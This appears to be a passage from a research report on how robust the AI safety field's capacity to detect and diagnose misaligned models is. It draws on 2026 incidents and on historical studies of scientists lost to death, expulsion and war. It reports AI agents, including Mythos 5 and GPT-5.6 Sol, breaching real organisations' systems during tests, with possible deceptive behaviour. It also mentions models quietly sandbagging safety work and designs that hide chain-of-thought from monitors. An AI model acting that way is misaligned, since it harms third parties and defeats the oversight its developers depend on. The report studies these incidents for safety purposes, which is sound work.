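Anthropic's case has by far the longest delay, though the search was quick. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest intrusion to April, so evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the company looked for it. Anthropic started to look only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the incidents came from just six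 of the runs it searched. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

Diagnosis was much slower, and even Anthropic's revised account of Mythos 5 named no single root cause.

The victims in this case did worse than Hugging Face. According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-in, and Anthropic had reached only two of the three when it published. Security staff can discover harm without knowing anything about AI, but many organisations have few such staff, and a small intrusion is easy to overlook.

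The people who ran the test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were themselves specialists. In 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity began on 25 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, and AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that AISI opened an investigation within an hour. Although the evaluators were experts, the first sign was one that any competent security team watches for.

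The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after noticing the misbehaviour. It was candid about what happened but tentative about why. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report names five factors that may have contributed, including the safeguards the institute had switched off and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents could not do online. Most of these factors concern the test itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Establishing whether the agents were deceptive would require the kind of close reading that METR did at OpenAI.

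### What security staff would miss

In these cases, most of the misbehaviour came to light through security staff and ordinary logs, while a much smaller group with access to the models' reasoning explained it. But all six episodes involved agents breaking into computer systems or taking steps towards it, and most came from cybersecurity tests. Such behaviour leaves angry victims, as well as stolen passwords and strange network traffic that security tools are built to find. A model that quietly slanted its research results, or deliberately did worse work when asked to help with safety, would leave none of these signs. The few specialists would probably have to detect that behaviour as well as diagnose it, rather than rely on the world's many security professionals to find it.

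Published incidents are also a skewed sample. If an alignment researcher spots something odd in a transcript and the company catches the problem early, it has no victim to notify and may never publish the incident. That would make specialists look less important to detection than they are. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing too, and there may be many. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems. This looks more like several companies checking their records at once than a sudden rise in misbehaviour. Developers may also have reasons to publicise such incidents. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected a stunt to show off the new models' power.

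The small size of METR's team is weak evidence that few people could have done its work. OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July and the investigators arrived that evening, so it needed people it already trusted who could start immediately. It might not have admitted ten more even if they had been available. The nine OpenAI researchers whom the team interviewed also helped explain the incident, and probably many others did too, since OpenAI says it reviewed millions of past model runs. Some of the most valuable outside work was not specific to AI. Checking whether a set of records is complete is routine in forensic investigation, and that check led OpenAI to hand over the larger set of transcripts. A good forensic analyst could presumably learn the rest faster than a beginner, though nobody seems to have tested how fast.

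The stronger evidence of scarcity is how much depended on Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt at the time. Two of METR's roughly 35 staff spent much of August on one incident, while Anthropic and AISI were dealing with incidents of their own. OpenAI might have found another team without them. If it had not, the only detailed public account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face would have been its own, which probably gives the wrong motive.

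## Losses the field has already had

Groups of safety researchers have broken up often enough to provide some small tests of the fragility argument. Since 2022 the field has been through the bankruptcy of a major donor, several team closures, a string of resignations and firings, and cuts at a government institute. These shocks were mild compared with a war or a pandemic, because nobody died, they came at different times, and nearly everyone could find similar work elsewhere. They can show whether the ability to detect misalignment survives when an employer or a donor fails, but they are very weak evidence of what would happen if the people were gone.

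### OpenAI's safety teams

The biggest documented loss of safety staff happened at OpenAI in 2024. The company had formed its Superalignment team a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists six more safety-minded people who had left since February, two of whom the company reportedly fired over alleged leaks.

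The departures continued over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, highly capable systems and that about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one former employee's count, and OpenAI's reply to the article gave no figure.

Most of the skill stayed in the AI industry. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on alignment, also went to Anthropic but left within months for the start-up Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, joined the same start-up. Several other researchers whom Goldman names also went to Anthropic. Some former Superalignment staff stayed at OpenAI, on teams where they could do similar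 work. The company evidently kept or rebuilt some of the skill, because its study of the model that misbehaved after training on inaccurate health information came after the team had closed.

But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic loses access to OpenAI's models, so fewer people can examine them even though the field's headcount is unchanged. Leike's team at OpenAI had also lost some of its capacity before its members left. He complained that they were struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised them 20% of its total.

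It is hard to tell whether OpenAI examined its models less well as a result. Its slow response to the Hugging Face attack two years later doesn't settle the question, because the early warnings did not reach the right people in time. A larger safety team might have noticed them, or might have had just as little contact with the people running the tests.

OpenAI has dissolved other teams since. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, the company broke up the team he had led, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI. Brundage went on to promote outside audits of AI companies, so independent oversight gained from his departure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company also broke up that team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Despite its name, the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity,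 so the field probably lost little detection skill when it closed. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called the change a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work, but could not say where.

### Research groups that closed

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In 2020, the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Its researchers had years to find other posts, so this is an easy test of whether a field can absorb a closure.

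Much of the institute's work continued elsewhere. McAleese counts 40 FTEs at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the institute and became independent before the closure, and 10 at the institute itself. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (Daily Nous, 2024) includes a statement from Oxford that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue in the field. However, the institute mainly did philosophy, forecasting and theory, so the survival of its ideas is poor evidence that a group of people who can diagnose a misbehaving model would also survive.

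*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists a 2024 closing date for three of its 70 technical organisations. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 10 FTEs, and a group at New York University, with 5. Together the three had 25 of the 629 FTEs in the full table, or 4%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in fact stayed open but gave up most of its technical research, which was largely abstract theory. It appears again in the non-technical table as an advocacy group of five.

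The New York group is the most relevant of the three because it studied the safety of language models. Its leader, Sam Bowman, works at Anthropic, so the expertise still exists, but outside academia.

The 4% figure is probably too low, because McAleese compiled his list in 2025 and could easily have missed small groups that had already closed. It also excludes teams, such as Superalignment, that were shut down within organisations that still exist.

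### Resignations

The best-known resignations of 2026 took less detection skill out of the field than the headlines suggested. Scripps News reported two in the same week of February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company reasons to manipulate its users, a worry more about the company's incentives than about misaligned models. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, was a more serious loss. Safeguards teams deal largely with misuse, but their methods for testing and monitoring models also help detect misalignment. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Sharma left to write and to study poetry, so he seems to have left the field, whereas most of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 took their skills to another employer.

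In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had helped to build Anthropic's models, so his departure did little to reduce the company's ability to check them.

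The reaction inside the company is more relevant to fragility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One was Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low. People who believe this and stay presumably think they can do more good inside the company. A single decision by managers, such as releasing a model safety staff considered dangerous, could change many of their minds at once.

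Kokotajlo described the 2024 departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", but staff could also leave together. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board gave way, but a mass departure would have removed both the people who built the models and the people who checked them. A walkout by safety staff alone would be smaller but would damage detection more, because development could continue with fewer people checking the models.

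### Donors and AI shares

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the whole staff of its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, resigned. The fund had become one of the largest donors to AI safety within a year of its launch. Some groups never received grants they had counted on, and others decided to return money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return $1.25 million. The collapse also led Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, to briefly pause most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much money was left.

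Detection work kept growing after FTX's collapse. All three evaluation organisations in McAleese's table are listed as founded in 2023, although METR's team had started inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022. By 2025, organisations founded in 2023 or later had 243 of the 604 active technical FTEs, or 40%. None of the organisations he lists closed in 2022 or 2023, but the table would not include projects that never started because FTX's money disappeared. Half of the evaluation FTEs are at the UK AI Security Institute, so some of the recovery was due to the British government rather than private donors.

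Private funding for the field still comes from a small group. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another important donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. It is unclear what share of today's safety budgets depends on these people. The British institute is less exposed to their decisions because it receives public money, and the AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

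Wealth from AI shares will probably become more important. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which must be in the company's shares, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. If a large part of that money goes to safety research, a crash in AI shares would reduce donations just as the companies were looking to cut spending on their own safety teams. Investors would presumably also put less into new models. FTX's collapse is a poor guide to such a crash, because other donors and the AI companies still had money in 2022. Donations from AI wealth could also compromise an evaluator's independence, because its funding might depend on the share price of a company whose models it tests.

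METR is in no immediate danger from a funding shock. Paying 35 employees $503,000 each, the top of its advertised pay range, would cost about $17.6 million a year. The roughly $71 million in commitments that Business Standard reports would cover about four years of those salaries, before computing and other costs. But commitments are only promises to pay, and some FTX grantees never received the money they were promised.

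### The US institute and work visas

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. In early 2025, the institute's director left, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared to lay off recently hired staff. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

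It is unclear how many technical people the institute lost. McAleese's table lists 10 FTEs there in 2025, under policy and governance, but has no figure from before the cuts. The centre has continued to test models, so the US government still has some evaluators. But the centre's new priorities are closer to misuse than to misalignment, and skilled evaluators who have to test for bioweapons knowledge have less time to look for deception. The government could change those priorities much faster than it could train a new team.

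Immigration rules affect how quickly American employers can replace staff or expand. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on some new petitions for the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. A year later he extended the requirement to 21 September 2027. By then, more than 700 petitions had included the payment (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*).

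The rule mainly covers people outside the United States. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* explains that the rule exempts people already in the country who are changing or extending their status. METR could usually hire a foreign graduate of Berkeley without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to bring someone over from London on a new H-1B. The fee is about a fifth of METR's top advertised salary, so METR or an AI company could afford it, but it would be a serious obstacle for a small university group.

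Employers do not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee for now, because courts have blocked it. A Washington court upheld the fee in December 2025, but a Massachusetts court struck it down in June 2026, partly because it considered the fee an unauthorised tax (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). At the end of September 2026, a California court blocked it too, including under the extension. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that the immigration service has begun to approve petitions without the payment, though some are still waiting. The government has appealed, and Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that the service intends to collect the money if the government wins.

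A second proposal, from the Department of Homeland Security, could affect more people. It would charge about $103,000 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people already in the country. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from that limit, so companies would pay most of the cost.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many AI safety researchers in the United States depend on work visas, so the amount of capacity that either rule puts at risk is unknown. Some established researchers can use other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. Others would probably work in London instead. Their move would barely reduce the world's supply of skill and would make it slightly less concentrated in the Bay Area, but they might lose access to the models they had expected to study.

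### Moves into the AI companies

Several people who left independent groups went to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith spent years on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a joint 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought, and both later joined OpenAI. People also move in the other direction. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and Brundage and Christiano are also former OpenAI employees. Nobody seems to have counted how many people move each way.

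When a skilled outsider joins a company, total capacity may well increase, because that person gains access that independent groups lack. But independent capacity falls, and the groups are small enough for a few departures to hurt. Five people would be a seventh of METR's staff and a quarter of Apollo's. The groups' independence is valuable because it lets them disagree with a company in public. After the Hugging Face attack, METR publicly contradicted OpenAI about the agents' motive, which OpenAI's employees might not have been free to do.

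Employees can also lose their access suddenly. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had been one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to disappear.

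OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were fired. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it says they mishandled, so outsiders have no good way to judge.

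The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were instrumental in METR's investigation, and one of them, Korbak, was the company's main technical contact for it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI can appoint another contact, but that person will have to learn what METR needs and win its trust. Other employees may also become more careful about what they tell outsiders, even when the company has approved the contact. The three are less than 1% of any count of the field, though, and can presumably find other work in it.

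OpenAI says it is still committed to placing outside assessors inside the company and is finalising contracts with them. It has run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. The three researchers fear the company will use the firings as an excuse to pull back, and the terms of the new contracts should show whether they are right.

They had also been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand. The investigation of the alleged leak reportedly began after an article said that the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. If companies adopt designs that hide the chain of thought, misalignment investigators will lose the kind of evidence they are best at interpreting, even if they all keep their jobs. OpenAI's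 research leaders agree that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

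## What happened to other sciences when experts were lost

AI safety has so far lost people mainly to other employers, but other sciences have lost them to death, expulsion and war. Economists treat such losses as natural experiments, because an outside event removes some scientists and spares others for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. If scientists who lost a colleague then do worse than similar scientists who did not, the loss is probably the cause. Most of these studies count papers, which is a crude way to judge whether a field can still do a particular job, such as working out why a model misbehaved. They are more informative about who suffers when an expert is lost, how long the damage lasts and who fills the gap.

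### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly. They chose the 112 from 10,349 elite researchers, about 5% of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. All 112 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active, and the study excluded anyone whose death colleagues might have expected. Using a national register of medical school staff, they identified 5,267 coauthors. They compared nearly all of these coauthors with similar researchers who had worked with an eminent scientist who survived.

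After the death, the coauthors' output, weighted toward papers in more heavily cited journals, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Part of the drop was work they would have done with the dead scientist, but their output with other people also fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. The researchers suggest that coauthors take time to use up the ideas a star leaves behind. A typical grant also runs for three to five years, which would delay the damage further.

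An 8% decline is small for any one person, but the average star had 47 coauthors on the register. Together they lost about as much work as four coauthors produce, or two to three if joint papers with the star don't count. The size of the loss is surprising because most of the relationships were weak. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the star died.

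Coauthors did no worse than others if they worked at the star's institution, had been the star's students, or had a star with links to the committees that award grants. Shared subject matter made more difference. The quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, against 6 to 7% for the rest. (The text of the paper gives 12.2% for this group, but its coefficients suggest this is roughly the extra loss, not the total.) Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial.

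The effect also shrank with experience, and coauthors more than 25 years past their final degree had no measurable loss. Few AI safety researchers are likely to be that far into their careers, so this evidence suggests that the death of a leading figure would hurt them more than it would hurt researchers in an older field.

A dead scientist's coauthors are only a small part of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at everyone who published on the same topics. It covered the deaths of 452 star scientists, including those who died after a long illness. For each of a star's recent papers, it defined a subfield as the set of papers that a text-matching algorithm rated most similar. This produced 3,076 subfields whose star had died and 31,142 comparable ones whose star was still alive.

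The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise had fully made up for the decline, which was possible because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with. Much of the new work was also good. Non-collaborators wrote 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1%, but no more that ended up in the least cited quarter.

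Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but most of the growth was in papers that did not build on the star's work. Growth was larger where the star had been highly cited (13%, against 4% elsewhere), which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. The stars had seldom held formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a committee that awarded federal medical research grants, and only three edited a journal.

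Whether outsiders would do the same in AI safety depends on how easily they can enter the field. Azoulay and colleagues used several measures of how closed a subfield was, and on each measure they split the subfields of the more highly cited stars into a more closed half and a less closed half. The table shows the growth in papers by non-collaborators after the star's death.

| Measure | Growth where the measure was low | Growth where it was high |
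|---|---|---|
| How tightly papers cluster around one topic | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references to papers in the same subfield | 17% | 10% |
| How often a scientist's coauthors also work with each other | 14% | 7% |
| Collaborators' editorials (a sign of influence at journals) | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators' seats on grant committees | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's funding | 19% | 9% |

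In every row, growth was lower where insiders were closer-knit or more powerful, but many of the differences could be due to chance, and the subfields may differ in other ways too. AI safety looks more like the right-hand column, because its groups share offices, a few donors provide much of the private money, and many of the leading people have worked together. Outsiders also need a company's permission to study its unreleased model, a barrier that the table does not measure. A biologist entering a dead colleague's subfield can usually get the same yeast. The researchers advise against applying their results to sciences where collaboration works differently.

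### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government removed many scientists at once, whereas deaths usually remove them one at a time. A 1933 law expelled public employees, including university staff, who had at least one Jewish grandparent or whom the regime considered politically unreliable. In 1933 and 1934, 13 to 18% of researchers at German universities lost their posts, including several Nobel laureates, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka [小野塚], 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars, while others at the same university lost none. Researchers can therefore compare scientists who stayed in badly hit departments with those who stayed in untouched ones.

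Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that scientists became less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones.

Losing a coauthor was more damaging. In a 2009 version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger estimated that losing a dismissed coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This estimate deserves less weight because the published paper's abstract omits it. But the dismissals and the sudden deaths, though decades apart and in different sciences, both measurably affected scientists who worked on the same problems as the lost expert, while working in the same place made no measurable difference.

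Students were more vulnerable to these losses than professors. In another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger explains that young researchers depend on their own department because they do not yet belong to a professional network outside it. He measured this for mathematics in *Quality Matters* (2010). When a department's professors were better by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between departments), a doctoral student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to eventually become a full professor. The expulsions therefore also damaged the generation that would have replaced the lost professors.

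*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings to Allied bombing. It found that departments that lost 10% of their scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, compared with 0.05 standard deviations less for those that lost 10% of their buildings and facilities. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals. Losing the best scientists did the most harm, according to an article on Waldinger's research by Clarivate, a citation data company.

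A department's output can fall even when the colleagues who stayed are no less productive, because the people who left had been producing some of it. The decline lasts until the department hires equally good replacements, and ambitious scientists may not want to join a department that has just lost its best people. So the damage was partly to institutions. Similarly, Apollo Research might never recover from losing its five best evaluators, even if the loss hardly affected the AI safety field as a whole.

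Other countries gained some of the expertise that Germany lost. A disproportionate share of the best refugee scientists moved to Britain and the United States, and several of the physicists helped build the first atomic bomb. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields.

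Refugees may have found it easier to settle in the United States if their field was already growing there. To account for this, Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they went afterwards, and still found a substantial increase. The refugees had this effect by drawing new researchers into their fields, not by making the Americans already working in them more productive.

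This is encouraging for AI safety, because it means skilled emigrants can create new expertise where they settle as well as bring their own. If a crisis in London pushed the UK institute's evaluators to Toronto or Singapore, they might attract people who would never have moved to London. But the evaluators would need a new agreement with every company whose models they wanted to test, whereas the chemists could work in any decent laboratory.

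### War, lockdown and lost funding

Science can also suffer when nobody dies or emigrates. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the effects of the First World War, which split the world's scientists into two camps that could no longer easily read each other's work. After the war, Allied scientists kept up a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues. The paper compares scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign research before 1914 with those who had relied on research from home.

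Scientists who had relied on foreign work published less in top journals and produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%, which suggests that the best work is hard to replace with work that is nearly as good.

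The companies' unreleased models and unpublished methods are the nearest equivalent in AI safety. Outside researchers already have little access to either, and a war or a diplomatic break could reduce it much further, for instance by stopping British evaluators from testing American models. There would be just as many outside researchers, but they would gradually know less about the systems they are supposed to understand.

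The best evidence from a current war is a survey of roughly 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in the autumn of 2022, reported in *The effects of war on Ukrainian research* (de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023). Nearly a fifth had left the country, and those who left tended to be the more active researchers. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that Ukraine had lost about 20% of its research capacity, measured by the time its scientists spent on research. Surveys like this probably miss some of the people the war hit hardest, such as soldiers at the front, so the real loss may have been larger. Even so, most Ukrainian scientists were still working as scientists months after the full-scale invasion began.

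The pandemic was a milder case, because lockdowns disrupted the work of far more scientists than the virus killed. *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (Myers et al., 2020) reports an April 2020 survey of about 4,500 lead researchers in the United States and Europe. Research time fell by 30 to 40% in laboratory sciences such as chemistry and biology, but much less in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics. Having a child under about five at home was associated with a further 17% loss of research time, other things being equal.

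Most AI safety research resembles computer science in this respect, so another lockdown would probably disrupt it relatively little. The main exception is work that companies allow only on their own premises. METR's three investigators had to visit OpenAI to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and a lockdown could have stopped them unless OpenAI had agreed to remote access. These figures are almost no help in predicting the effects of a pandemic that killed or disabled a large share of researchers.

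When the Soviet Union collapsed, the government stopped paying its scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) examines an emergency programme, funded by the financier George Soros, that gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists. Applicants qualified by publishing enough papers in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare people just above the threshold with nearly identical people just below it, who got nothing. The grants more than doubled the recipients' publications and made them more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted for years.

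At $500 each, those grants cost about $14 million at the time, which is less than a year of METR's salaries at the top of its advertised range. A rescue in AI safety would have to be much more expensive per person, because $500 was a lot of money to a Russian physicist with few other ways to earn a living in 1993, while an unemployed evaluator in Berkeley can earn several hundred thousand dollars a year training models. But the speed of the grants probably mattered as much as the amount. After FTX collapsed, other donors filled part of the gap, and a reserve that could pay salaries for six months would give them time to do so again.

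### How far the results transfer to AI safety

The German evidence on whether people or equipment are harder to replace is clear, but it may not apply to AI. Waldinger studied departments whose physicists and chemists mostly needed laboratories that a university could rebuild within a few years. Research now depends on far more expensive equipment, and an AI evaluator needs a frontier model and the computing power to run it. A safety group could not afford to build such a model, so losing access might do more lasting damage than bombing did to German chemistry.

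The evidence on colleagues is easier to apply. When an expert is lost, former collaborators usually become less productive, colleagues who only worked nearby usually don't, and outsiders can replace the lost output if they can enter the field. This implies that moving some people out of shared offices would not by itself make AI safety much more robust. It would protect them from a fire or an earthquake, but they would depend just as much on the same few people for ideas. A field with many remote workers may also have more distant coauthors, who would survive a local disaster but lose some productivity.

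The comparison is more hopeful about outsiders replacing lost experts. The American life sciences had more than 200,000 medical school faculty members, so a subfield that lost its star had many people to draw on. AI safety can also draw on the many thousands of machine-learning researchers who work on something else. They already understand how models are built, and learning to investigate one probably takes less time than retraining a cardiologist as a geneticist. The field's recent growth, much of it at new organisations, supports this. However, newcomers entered the life sciences when a subfield had lost its star but still had funding. After a war or a crash, machine-learning researchers might be out of work, in the army or busy keeping their own companies in business.

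Lost AI safety experts would probably take longer to replace than the field's current growth rate suggests. At McAleese's figure of 21% a year, the field would take about a year to replace 18% of its people, the upper end of the German losses, and nearly five years to replace 60%, roughly the share that works in the Bay Area and London. But a field that has just lost its teachers is unlikely to keep growing at its old rate, and the experience of the German mathematics students suggests that newcomers would learn less. Meanwhile, if developers kept releasing models, the smaller group would have more of them to examine. A five-year recovery is acceptable for a branch of cell biology, but it is a long time to go without competent checks on increasingly capable AI systems.

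Paper counts also don't show whether a field has lost a capability or only become slower. A field that publishes 20% fewer papers can usually still do everything it did before, but more slowly. Some detection tasks are similar. A smaller team could still search old transcripts, for example, but would finish late. Other tasks need a particular combination of skills at a particular moment. If the only team able to read a model's internal activations has gone when the company must decide whether to release that model, the average output of the remaining researchers is irrelevant. The Hugging Face investigation came close to this situation because it depended on three people being free at short notice.

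None of these studies covers a case where the world lost most of its experts in a field. Germany dismissed fewer than a fifth of its university researchers, and many of them carried on abroad. Biologists lost one eminent colleague at a time, and Ukraine's scientists could still read foreign journals and take jobs in Poland. In each case, a larger scientific community remained intact and could train people, hire refugees or take over a neglected problem. For AI safety, that community would be much smaller if the Bay Area and London were hit together. Based on these studies, we can be fairly confident that AI safety could survive losing 10 or 20% of its people, especially if the losses were spread across employers and funding continued. The studies provide very little basis for predicting what would happen if it lost more than half.

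## Case histories of know-how that was lost or recovered

Histories of single technologies can sometimes show the loss of a particular ability, which counts of published papers miss. Many involve tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and never fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a stricter definition, in which tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents or computer files. If the judgment of people who diagnose misalignment is tacit in this sense, papers and software would not replace them.

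### The TEA laser

In the classic study, *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

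Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although plenty were available and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. The person they learned from also had to have built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser, and both failed.

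Even people with working lasers often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and created the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. A further group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

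Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Rival British laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Franker papers might have prevented some of the failures. Collins also admits that the case suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. But even when a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, an American laboratory telephoned its authors before following it.

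A later study by Collins is closer to misalignment detection because it concerns the skill of making a measurement. Russian physicists had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and no one in the West repeated the result for about 20 years. Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement. In the meantime, a Western laboratory that measured a greater loss could not easily tell whether the Russians were wrong or its own technique was poor.

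### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapon design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them to some degree, even with the old drawings.

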